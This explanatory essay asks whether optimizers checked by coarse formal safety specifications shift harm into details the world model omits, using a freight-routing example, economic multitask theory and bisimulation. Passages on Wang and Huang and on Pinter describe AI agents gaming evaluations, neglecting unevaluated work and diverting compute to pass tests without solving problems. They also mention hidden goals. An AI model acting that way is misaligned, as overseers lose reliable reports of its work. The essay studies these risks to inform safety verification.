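# Can an optimizer move harm below the level of detail a safety specification checks?

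## What a coarse safety specification checks and what it cannot see

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects of an AI system on the world are acceptable. Control engineers routinely write such statements, for instance to show that a drone stays inside a safe region. Since 2024, a group of AI researchers has argued for extending this practice to far more capable systems, so that a plan is carried out only after a proof that it meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. But a specification can limit only quantities represented in a mathematical model of the world, and models leave most of the world out. For example, a model of a city's air may include the average pollution level but not the level on any single street.

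People disagree about how much that omission matters. An optimizer is a program that searches many candidate plans for the one that scores best on some objective. Some argue that a capable optimizer limited only by averages and totals will tend toward plans whose harm falls in the omitted details, or on small groups of people. Others argue that coarse limits usually restrain fine-grained behavior too. The disagreement is easy to muddle because a proof about an average does cover a great deal, and each side is right about a different part of what it covers or leaves out.

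### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define guaranteed safe AI through three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states mathematically, in the world model's variables, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds how far it does, relative to the world model. They argue that testing, the current practice, cannot guarantee safety. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

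An appendix gives the formal version. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. Because the specification does not take the world itself as an input, two situations that the model does not distinguish get the same number, however much the difference matters to the people living in them.

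Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should include all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them conservatively, which means allowing for more outcomes than can actually occur. An effect counts as relevant only if it bears on the specification, so the model can omit a harmful effect that does not. They say the model need not be complete and needs only enough detail to express the specifications of interest. A more abstract model may even make a specification easier to write and verify, with some loss of accuracy. So if the specification concerns a city-wide average, a model that predicts only the average can fully meet their demand.

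Noticing what the average leaves out then depends on another part of the definition, which says that the specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Encoding those criteria is difficult. The paper ranks specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written specifications for limited, tractable properties are at level 3, and a cap on average pollution belongs there.

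### The research program in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs this line of work with £59 million through a program that runs to the end of 2027. Dalrymple, who directed the program at first, said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA therefore stopped selecting a team to build specialized AI for the verification workflow, since general models would probably acquire most of the skills anyway, and moved the money into tools for modeling and proof.

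The agency also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software steers physical operations such as a power grid. According to ARIA's program web page, *Safeguarded AI*, £22 million now goes to eight cybersecurity projects. Logistics remains part of the program. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Ammann's program thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, still lists transport routing, fleet planning and supply chains as possible applications.

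Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, argues in that thesis that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must audit carefully. Making proofs easier to find does not fix a specification that omits something it should include.

Bengio has taken a different approach, using an AI that only estimates the probabilities of events. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case for this predictor, which could act as a guardrail by withholding answers it rates as too risky. The underlying paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. Its safety case rests on stated assumptions and does not cover honest one-off mistakes.

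### A freight planner and its cells

In a hypothetical city of 100 equally populated neighborhoods, an AI system plans freight routes. The world model tracks only the average pollution that the trucks add, and the specification caps that average at 5 units. Added pollution harms residents once it reaches 20 units in their neighborhood. The system can choose between two plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
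|---|---|---|
| Added pollution | 4.8 units in every neighborhood | 96 units in five neighborhoods, none in the other 95 |
| City-wide average | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Result of the check | passes | passes |
| Neighborhoods at 20 units or more | 0 | 5 |
| Cost | 100 | 80 |

The average is a *coarse variable*, a quantity the world model tracks that summarizes many finer facts. A *fine state* is a full description of the situation, including the details the model leaves out. Here it includes at least the 100 neighborhood figures, and in a real city it would include much more. A *cell* is the set of all fine states that share the same values of the coarse variables. Plans A and B lead to the same cell because both give an average of 4.8. *Resolution* is how finely the coarse variables divide the fine states into cells. Ten district averages would give a higher resolution than one city average.

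*Hidden harm* is harm that differs between fine states in the same cell. Plan B harms five neighborhoods and plan A harms none, but their averages are equal, so a specification that checks only the average must pass both or reject both. Let c(x) be the coarse value of a fine state x, and h(x) the harm in it. The specification can depend only on c(x), so it can express harm exactly when h is constant on every cell, that is, when h(x) = g(c(x)) for some function g. One pair of states with equal c and unequal h rules out such a g, and the two plans are such a pair.

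Moving the threshold does not help with this. A cap of 4 would rule out both plans, but it would admit both a version of B with 80 units in each of five neighborhoods and a harmless plan with 4 units everywhere. A lower cap changes which cells pass, but not how much the plans within each cell vary.

### What a sound proof covers

Coarse models still have a respectable mathematical basis. An abstraction is a simplified description that stands in for a more detailed one, and it is *sound* if it permits everything that can really happen. Soundness is tested one step at a time. When the real system moves from any fine state and the result is summarized in coarse variables, that summary must be among the outcomes the coarse model allows from a summary of the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues write the real dynamics as f, the summarizing relation as a and the coarse dynamics as g, and require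 that f followed by a stay within a followed by g.

If a plan could produce any average between 4.5 and 4.8, a model that allows anything between 4 and 5 is sound, and a model that predicts exactly 4.6 is not. A sound model may raise a false alarm over an outcome that could never occur, but if every outcome it allows respects the cap, so does every real one. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that too many false alarms can make verification useless.

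Nondeterminism is one way to build in that slack. A nondeterministic model of a truck driver lists the behaviors the driver might show without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification against each one. A probabilistic model, by contrast, might assign a 70 percent chance to the highway and 30 percent to the side streets. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterministic models for humans and other systems too complex to predict both accurately and intelligibly.

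A sound proof that average pollution stays at or below 5 units holds for every fine state in every cell the plan can reach, whether the pollution is spread evenly or concentrated in five neighborhoods or on one street. A smarter optimizer cannot get around this guarantee, because no fine state in those cells has an average above 5. But the proof gives no information about properties the coarse variables cannot express, such as whether any neighborhood reaches 20 units, so it does not protect the five neighborhoods.

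Overapproximation alone does not rule out harm to single neighborhoods. If the modelers allow for any wind and any driver, the range of possible averages widens and the proof becomes more robust, but it still covers only averages. To protect single neighborhoods, the modelers have to account for neighborhood harm, which they can do conservatively without adding a variable. In a cell with average m, the worst fine state puts all 100m units in one neighborhood. Harm is therefore impossible if 100m is below 20, that is, if the average stays below 0.2. Keeping the average below that level would be sufficient for safety but far from necessary. This cap would reject plan A, which harms nobody, for exceeding the limit 24 times over.

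A guarantee can also fail because the abstraction was never sound. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery robot that learns its way around a warehouse mainly from the central corridor. It then finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use the same route and the model has no data on them. The specification does forbid collisions, so the error is in the model. Similar failures have happened in real systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

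We can account for errors of this sort by lowering our confidence in the proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which is about 90 percent for an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps. This adjustment does not apply to plan B, because the model predicted the average correctly and the proof was valid.

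Systems engineers distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), terms that Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from an AI safety conference. Plan B passes verification, and catching the fault in the specification is the job of validation. This difficulty is much older than AI planners. Seshia observed in *Sciduction* (2012) that deciding when verification is finished often depends on whether the engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a related worry, about the accuracy of world models, that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world and that a formal model at least lets others inspect them. That seems right, and it applies to specifications too, but an inspector still has to think of checking neighborhoods.

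### Where hidden harm can fall

In the freight example, the harm falls on a *subgroup*, a part of a population smaller than the groups the specification names. The model tracks the right quantity, pollution, but averaging it over people hides the harm. The remedy, reporting pollution for smaller groups, is at least easy to describe.

Harm can also fall in an *unmodeled sub-state*, a detail that the model does not track for anyone. Suppose two versions of plan A each add 4.8 units of pollution to every neighborhood over the day. One spreads it evenly across 24 hours, while the other releases it all during the hour when children walk to school. Splitting the city into 100 neighborhoods, or 10,000, would not distinguish these plans, because the missing variable is time. The modelers must first realize what they have left out. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that they always can, since it may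 be impossible even to define all the variables of an environment, let alone model its behavior. The mathematics of cells is the same for subgroups and unmodeled sub-states, but an auditor can use a census to look for harmed subgroups and has no comparable way to look for an unknown variable.

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect plan B, because a cell may contain fine states that are terrible but that no planner would have cause to produce. The reason for worry is *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly a search or training process selects for plans that score well on its objective. A planner that compares ten billion routes exerts far more of it than one that compares ten.

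Average pollution is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations, but they warn that it may reliably diverge from harm when a system optimizes for it. This is *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it. They infer that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain dependable, especially for a system that is good at planning.

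In the freight example, pollution is capped rather than minimized, so a planner gains nothing by cutting the average from 4.8 to 3. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so as to relieve optimization pressure. The freight planner is still under pressure to cut costs, which affects the choices the cap leaves open, both among passing cells and among the fine states inside them. *Relocation* is a shift of harm from checked variables to unchecked ones, caused by selection among plans that pass the check. Plan B passes and saves 20, so a search for the cheapest passing plan returns B rather than A. The cap still limits how many neighborhoods any passing plan can push to 20 units.

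## The case that an optimizer will move harm to where the specification does not look

Plan B would matter little if it were a freak case. The argument that it is typical has four premises.

1. Many plans pass the check.
2. The plans that pass differ in how much hidden harm they do.
3. Some of that hidden harm makes the task cheaper.
4. The optimizer returns the cheapest plan that passes.

If all four are true, the optimizer will tend to return a plan that does hidden harm. The freight example meets all four. Plans A and B both pass with the same average of 4.8 units, but B harms five neighborhoods and A harms none. B costs 80 and A costs 100, perhaps because running every truck down one short corridor saves fuel and drivers' hours. The planner compares costs, so it returns B.

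The first two premises are hard to deny. A specification that only one plan could pass would leave a planner nothing to choose, and any model that people can work with leaves out most of the differences between plans. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a transit model that represents a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. The paper adds that modelers often write ethical standards into such models as constraints, like the pollution cap in the freight problem. The fourth premise is close to a definition of an optimizer, though real searches only approximate it and a weak one may miss the cheapest plan.

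The argument needs a stronger claim than the wording of premise 3 suggests. The cheapest harmful plan that passes must cost less than the cheapest harmless plan that passes, not just less than some harmless plan. Suppose there is also a plan C, which delivers at night when the roads are clear, adds 4 units of pollution in every neighborhood and costs 75. The planner then returns C and harms nobody, even though B is still cheaper than A. So premise 3 is an empirical claim about a particular task, and it can be false.

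Where it is true, the size of the saving doesn't matter. The optimizer would still choose Plan B at a cost of 99.99, because the objective gives zero weight to harm in a neighborhood, so it would accept any amount of that harm to save a cent. A human dispatcher who noticed the five neighborhoods would presumably pay the extra cent to avoid harming them.

This can happen without malice or any attempt to fool the verifier. The planner has no variable for a harmed neighborhood, and it would have returned the harmless plan if that plan had scored best on its objective.

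### Russell's remark about unconstrained variables

In AI, the best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) was part of an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which described the fear of machines taking over as a kind of religious mythology that distracts people from practical problems. Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* shows that he was worried about machines' ability to make high-quality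 decisions, not about their becoming conscious.

The remark has drawn at least two objections. The essay *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says the remark is probably true when a system pushes some variable as high or as low as it will go, but less obviously true when the variables need only reach plausible values. A pollution cap is the less obvious case, because an average of 5 is a plausible value. But the freight planner also pushes cost as low as it will go.

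The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* makes the other objection, that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty does give a planner a reason to avoid extremes, but only those that might raise its own costs or affect a variable that the specification checks. It therefore has a reason to avoid a route that might flood, but no reason to avoid one that might make children ill if the illness would affect neither its costs nor a checked variable.

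Russell's remark also leaves out why a variable that the objective ignores should change at all. For example, if the color of the trucks has no effect on cost, a cost-minimizing planner has no reason to paint them any particular color.

### Why ignored attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, supply the missing reason, which is that the things people value compete for shared resources.

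Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by L attributes. A person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. So does a second function, C, which measures how much of the world's limited resources a state uses. A state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute i also has a lowest possible value, b<sub>i</sub>. The person can change the world only through a robot, which maximizes a proxy objective that mentions only J of the attributes, with J less than L. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run it gets arbitrarily close to the best feasible proxy score. They assume nothing else about how the robot searches.

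Their Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions. If the robot's path settles down to a final state, then every unmentioned attribute in that state is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute ended above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the original state was not final.

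The minimum may be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the final state may not even be suboptimal. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss is certain to be large. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. For sets like these, compact means bounded, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy must eventually push utility to u or lower, however low u is, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

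The proof uses the same swap as before. If the set of states at least as good as u is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise the score further by lowering an unmentioned attribute and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the set, and a robot that gets close enough to them ends up in a state worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest remedies, such as letting people revise the proxy as the robot works, but for a fixed proxy the result holds for any search algorithm.

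Compactness fails, for example, when utility is the sum of two attributes and resources limit that sum to 10. The robot can trade one attribute for the other without limit, even to a million and minus 999,990, and utility stays at 10. People lose nothing because they are willing to trade the attributes at exactly the rate the world allows. The condition is more plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from putting a little more of the scarce resource into it. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. The robot then keeps adding to things people already have plenty of, at the expense of things they are short of.

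Their example is a recommender system, the software that decides which posts a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents finite user attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

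Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), which uses up the whole limit. It maximizes the proxy by dropping diversity and well-being to zero and splitting the limit evenly between the other two attributes, which gives about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

Starting at (5, 5, 5, 5) slightly biases the test against the system, because that is the best possible state and any move away from it is a loss. In the other rows of this table, the system starts from different states and still ends in the same one.

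| Starting state | Proxy at start | Utility at start | Highest utility on the way | Utility at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 14.1 |
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | at least 14.1 | 14.1 |

The second row is closer to the case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, in which the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and utility rises before it falls. (The figure of 20 assumes that the system raises both proxy attributes together and lowers the other two together.) Someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement and could not tell when utility began to fall.

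In the third row, the starting point is so wasteful that even a badly incomplete proxy leaves people much better off. The floor at zero also limits how much anyone can lose. The unlimited losses of Theorem 2 require attributes that can keep falling long after the situation has become terrible. Real attributes differ in how far they can fall. A neighborhood's air quality can drop until the air is lethal, but the worst that can happen to the variety in a news feed is that none is left.

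### From an incomplete objective to a cap

These theorems are about an incomplete objective, but a safety specification is a constraint. The cap on average pollution only rules out some of the freight planner's possible plans.

Part of the result still applies. The planner's objective is cost, which leaves out air quality everywhere, and the specification adds back only the city-wide average. If lowering any attribute missing from both would save money without pushing the average over the cap, a planner that has not lowered it has not found the cheapest plan. This is the swap from Theorem 1, with the cap as an added condition.

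The swap shows that unchecked attributes do badly, but it does not show that the check made them worse. Suppose that without a cap, the planner would have sent 200 units of pollution through the same five neighborhoods. The cap then cut that to 96, which helped the neighborhoods without making them safe. The claim that checking one quantity pushes harm into another is stronger, and whether it holds depends on what the optimizer does when a cap rules out its first choice.

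For example, a factory has ten units of waste to get rid of. It can release an amount v where inspectors see it, release an amount h where they do not, and abate an amount a by treating it so that it harms nobody. The three amounts must add up to ten. The total cost is v²/2 + h² + a², so each method gets more expensive per unit the more the factory uses it, and visible release is the cheapest for a given amount.

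The factory minimizes its cost when the next unit would cost the same by every method, since otherwise it could save money by switching. The next unit costs v by visible release, 2h by hidden release and 2a by abatement. Without a cap, the cheapest mix is therefore v = 5 and h = a = 2.5. A cap on visible waste fixes v, and the factory splits the rest evenly between hiding and abating. The last two columns of the table count the damage from one unit of visible waste as 1.

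| Cap on visible waste | Visible | Hidden | Abated | Cost | Damage if hidden waste is equally harmful | Damage if hidden waste is three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 26 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 34 | 6 | 14 |

Of each unit of visible waste that the cap removes, half is hidden and half is eliminated, so the cap reduces total waste even though it relocates some. Total damage rises only if hidden waste is more than twice as harmful per unit as visible waste. At exactly twice, the damage is 10 in every row, so the cap doesn't change it.

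The figure of one half comes from assuming that hiding and abating cost the same. Suppose instead that hiding costs p·h² and abating costs q·a². The share of removed waste that is hidden is then q/(p + q). If hiding costs half as much as abating, two thirds of the waste is hidden, and the cap backfires once hidden waste is more than one and a half times as harmful. If hiding costs nine times as much, only a tenth is hidden, and the cap backfires only if hidden waste is more than ten times as harmful. A regulator can therefore improve a coarse cap without measuring anything new, by making abating cheaper or hiding more expensive.

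The example also qualifies Russell's remark. Hidden waste rises from 2.5 to 4 units, which is not an extreme value, because each further unit costs more to hide. A quarter of the waste was already hidden before the cap, so the cap caused only 1.5 of the 4 hidden units. An auditor who attributed all 4 to the cap would overstate its effect by more than a factor of two.

### The older version in economics

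Economists worked out much of this well before anyone applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who pays a worker for several tasks but can measure only some of them. One example was the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Another example was a factory that pays by the piece. If nobody can measure quality, workers may make more pieces of worse quality. If the factory monitors quality, they may wear out the shared machines instead, in which case the new check has moved the harm to something else that nobody measures.

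Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The contractor finds an hour of work equally hard whatever the task. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed earns something and an hour spent on detail earns nothing, so attention to detail drops to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the homeowner should pay a fixed wage instead of a bonus. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work willingly. A contractor on a fixed wage has no financial reason to prefer one task to another, and so will divide that work as the homeowner asks.

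This is close to Theorem 1, and for the same reason, because both tasks draw on a single pool of effort. But unlike the contractor on a fixed wage, an optimizer that minimizes cost is indifferent only between plans with exactly the same cost, so wishes that nobody has written down can rarely affect which plan it chooses.

The result is less stark when the tasks are not perfect substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) contains a plain definition: two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of a little more effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for how strongly to reward the measured task when the other one cannot be measured. Leaving out the part that deals with risk and measurement error, it is

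reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder a little more of one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose a little more drilling is worth 3 and a little more creative teaching is worth 4. If the tasks are substitutes and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½, the right reward for drilling is 3 − 2 = 1, a third of what drilling is worth. If they are complements and the ratio is −½, the right reward is 3 + 2 = 5, more than drilling is worth, because drilling now also leads to more creative teaching. The same incentive can therefore do damage in one school and good in another, and no one could tell which school they were in from the test scores alone.

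Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss constraints, which are closer to safety specifications, and treat them as a substitute for rewards. An employer who cannot measure how well a salesperson looks after customers can remove a temptation by forbidding the salesperson to sell rival products on company time. This works if the employer can name the competing activity and notice when it happens. Neither condition holds for hidden harm if the world model has no variable for it.

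Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the analysis to AI agents. In their model, an agent's work has N dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. The agent partly shares its designers' values and partly responds to the evaluation, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the evaluation. When the agent chooses where to put effort, an evaluated dimension counts for 1 − λ times its true value plus λ times its reward, and an unevaluated dimension counts for only the first term. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unevaluated dimensions than the designers would want, and that under ordinary conditions it puts in less. For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is evaluated, λ is one half, the reward equals the true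 value, and quality grows with the square root of effort. An agent with ten hours then spends eight on the evaluated dimension and two on the other, while the designers would have wanted five on each.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools interact in pairs. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a dimension, ten tools give 55 dimensions and a hundred tools give 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions but only 500 of the 5,050. The arithmetic is right and gives good reason to expect specifications for complex agents to leave a lot out.

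The distortion does not necessarily grow too, although Wang and Huang say it does. In their model, an agent that is not evaluated at all would discount every dimension by the same factor, so it would divide its effort exactly as its designers wished. Distortion comes from the contrast between what the evaluation covers and what it misses, so an evaluation that covers almost nothing may cause little distortion. This argument depends on the agent sharing its designers' values to some extent, and the freight planner does not share them at all.

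*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how much a partial stake in the right outcome can restrain an agent. In the model, firms give AI agents computing capacity, and the agents may divert some of it to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task. As it diverts more capacity, each further unit adds less to the score and reduces profit by more, so the agent can stop partway. Wages strengthen this effect because firms with less useful AI hire fewer people, which lowers wages and makes the remaining useful work more profitable at the margin.

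Pinter also finds an opposing effect. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms at once. Such a loss would cut profits but not the agent's score, so a higher risk makes honest work less attractive. The economy can then have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked several frontier AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers, which are educated guesses rather than measurements, implied only the outcome with relatively little diversion.

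In Pinter's model, the agent loses something it values through diversion, and this is the feature that matters for hidden harm. The residents of the five neighborhoods have no comparable way to influence the freight planner. They might gain one if their complaints led to fines or road closures, which would raise the cost of plan B, but this would affect the planner's choice only if its cost estimate included the increase.

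### What a model cannot represent

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) explain in *Extinction Risks from AI* why running the planner in the world model many times and looking for harm can fail to settle the matter. They ask what a mathematical model must contain to help anyone judge the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on the hypothesis.

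Kovarik and colleagues start with the example of a rocket. Alice has pointed it straight at the Moon, and Bob expects it to miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. Alice and Bob could test his argument with quite a crude model, but not with one in which the Moon stands still. In that model the rocket would hit every time, which would be no evidence against Bob. By the same reasoning, one of the conditions that Kovarik and colleagues set for their own question is that the model must allow outcomes that represent human extinction. A perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe would fail this condition.

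A world model that tracks only average pollution cannot represent harm to a particular neighborhood. A verifier could check a million plans in that model without finding a harmed neighborhood, but this should not reassure anyone, because the result would have been the same if every plan had poisoned somebody. Even a rough model would help if it could represent harm to individual neighborhoods.

In the case of extinction, Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model meeting all of their conditions might be too complicated for anyone to prove much about, since each condition adds complexity. The lack of a rigorous proof of danger would then be only weak evidence that there is no danger. Hidden harm is usually easier to analyze, because a model with 100 neighborhoods is still manageable, but the difficulty is just as great when the harm lies in details that nobody has thought of.

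The same test applies to the models behind the argument for relocation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering any one attribute always frees resources for raising another. Their model therefore rules out a case where advertisers abandon a platform once its community deteriorates, so that revenue and well-being fall together. The waste example has a similar limitation, because the factory can adjust hidden waste separately from visible waste but has no option, such as a cleaner process, that would reduce both. These models show what follows if hidden harm saves money, but they cannot be evidence that it does, because they were built on that assumption.

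## The case that coarse limits also restrain fine-grained behavior

A specification can protect people whom its world model does not represent. Five separate arguments support this view, based on arithmetic, how systems change over time, causes shared by visible and hidden harms, the number of variables a specification can check, and limits on an optimizer's goals and control. The arithmetic argument is a theorem and applies even to a perfect planner. Whether the other four hold depends on facts about the task.

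### A cap on the average limits every part

The freight specification caps average added pollution at 5 units across 100 neighborhoods, so the total cannot exceed 500 units. At most 25 neighborhoods can reach the harmful level of 20, because each one that does adds at least 20 units to the total. No single neighborhood can exceed 500. The general rule is *Markov's inequality*: if no value is negative, the share of values at or above t is at most the mean divided by t.

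The rule also holds when the pollution is divided in ways nobody has thought of. If a specification caps a neighborhood's total for the day, the pollution in any one hour cannot exceed that cap, even if the world model does not represent hours.

The limit still permits a lot, though. A plan that adds 20 units in 25 neighborhoods and none in the other 75 averages 5, so the average alone cannot give a better bound. A limit on the average also protects each part less as the parts get smaller. In a city of 10,000 equal streets with the same average, at most a quarter can reach 20 units, but a single street could in principle receive 50,000.

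How much this matters depends on how harm increases with pollution. If every unit of pollution did the same damage wherever it fell, the average would determine the total damage, and plans with the same average could differ only in who was harmed. In the freight example, concentrating pollution increases the total damage because harm starts at a threshold.

The argument fails if values can be negative. Suppose the planner also moves existing traffic, so that 50 neighborhoods lose 10 units each. The other 50 can then gain 20 units each, and the average is still 5. The number of harmed neighborhoods has doubled from 25 to 50. The argument also doesn't cover harms that do not depend on the capped quantity, such as traffic accidents.

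A different coarse variable can limit concentrated pollution much better. Suppose the specification caps the average of the *squared* pollution figures at 25, the value that 5 units everywhere would give. The squares then add up to at most 2,500. A neighborhood at 20 units uses 400 of that, so at most six neighborhoods can reach 20, and none can exceed 50. Plan A passes with an average square of about 23, and plan B fails with about 461. The check still uses a single number for the whole city, but the world model now has to predict how unevenly the pollution falls.

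### When fine states in a cell behave alike

A coarse check loses nothing if the fine states in each cell are interchangeable. Among other things, they must lead to the same coarse future. Suppose two roads, north and south, lead out of a freight depot. Each day a clear road jams with probability 0.1 and a jammed road clears with probability 0.5, independently of the other road. The world model tracks only the number of jammed roads. If one road is jammed today, the probabilities for tomorrow's number don't depend on which road it is. The chance that both are clear tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 either way, and the chances of one jam and of two jams are also the same.

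This system is a *Markov chain*: it moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A grouping of states into cells is *lumpable* if states in the same cell always have the same total probability of moving to any given cell. The coarse model then predicts the coarse variables as well as a full model could. If the south road cleared with probability 0.2, the grouping would not be lumpable, because a jam in the south would leave only a 0.18 chance of two clear roads tomorrow.

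Lumpability alone does not rule out hidden harm. If the north road passes a school, a jam there may harm children while a jam in the south harms nobody, but the model counts one jam in both cases. *Bisimulation* is stricter because it also takes labels into account. Under the definition in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025), two states are bisimilar only if they have the same label and their possible next states can be matched so that each pair is also bisimilar.

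PCTL is a formal language for statements such as "the probability of a collision within 100 steps is below one in a million", and Dalrymple and colleagues mention it as a possible language for safety specifications. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) explains that bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same PCTL statements. Verifiers therefore save work by merging bisimilar states before they start, without changing which PCTL statements hold.

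But the guarantee covers only statements about the labels. If the modelers add a label for "children exposed", the two jams are no longer bisimilar and the model has to distinguish them. Otherwise, the merged model is valid even though it contains no information about the children. *Design and Optimisation of the FlyFast Front-end for Attribute-based Coordination* (2017), a paper on a model-checking tool, describes bisimilarity as a way of abstracting from "details that are irrelevant", but which details count as irrelevant depends on the labels the modelers choose.

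Exact bisimulation is also fragile. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls it "too stringent", because any difference in reward separates two states, however small, even when merging them would be safe. Ferns and colleagues had dealt with this in 2004 by replacing the yes-or-no relation with a distance, in a result that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) sets out. Their version concerns the best total reward that an agent can obtain from each state. For a fixed plan, with harm in place of reward, the distance between states x and y is

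d(x, y) = |h(x) − h(y)| + γ × W(x, y).

Here h is the harm done today, and W is the average distance between tomorrow's states after matching them as closely as possible. The number γ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The total discounted harm that follows from x differs from the total that follows from y by at most d(x, y). This is a *Lipschitz bound*, meaning the difference in outcomes never exceeds a fixed multiple, here 1, of the distance between the starting points.

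For example, suppose one state does 2 units of harm a day, another does 2.1, and γ is 0.9. If both lead to the same state tomorrow, the distance d between them is 0.1. If each state persists forever, d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 1. When all the states in a cell are within 1 of each other, the cell can hide at most 1 unit of total harm.

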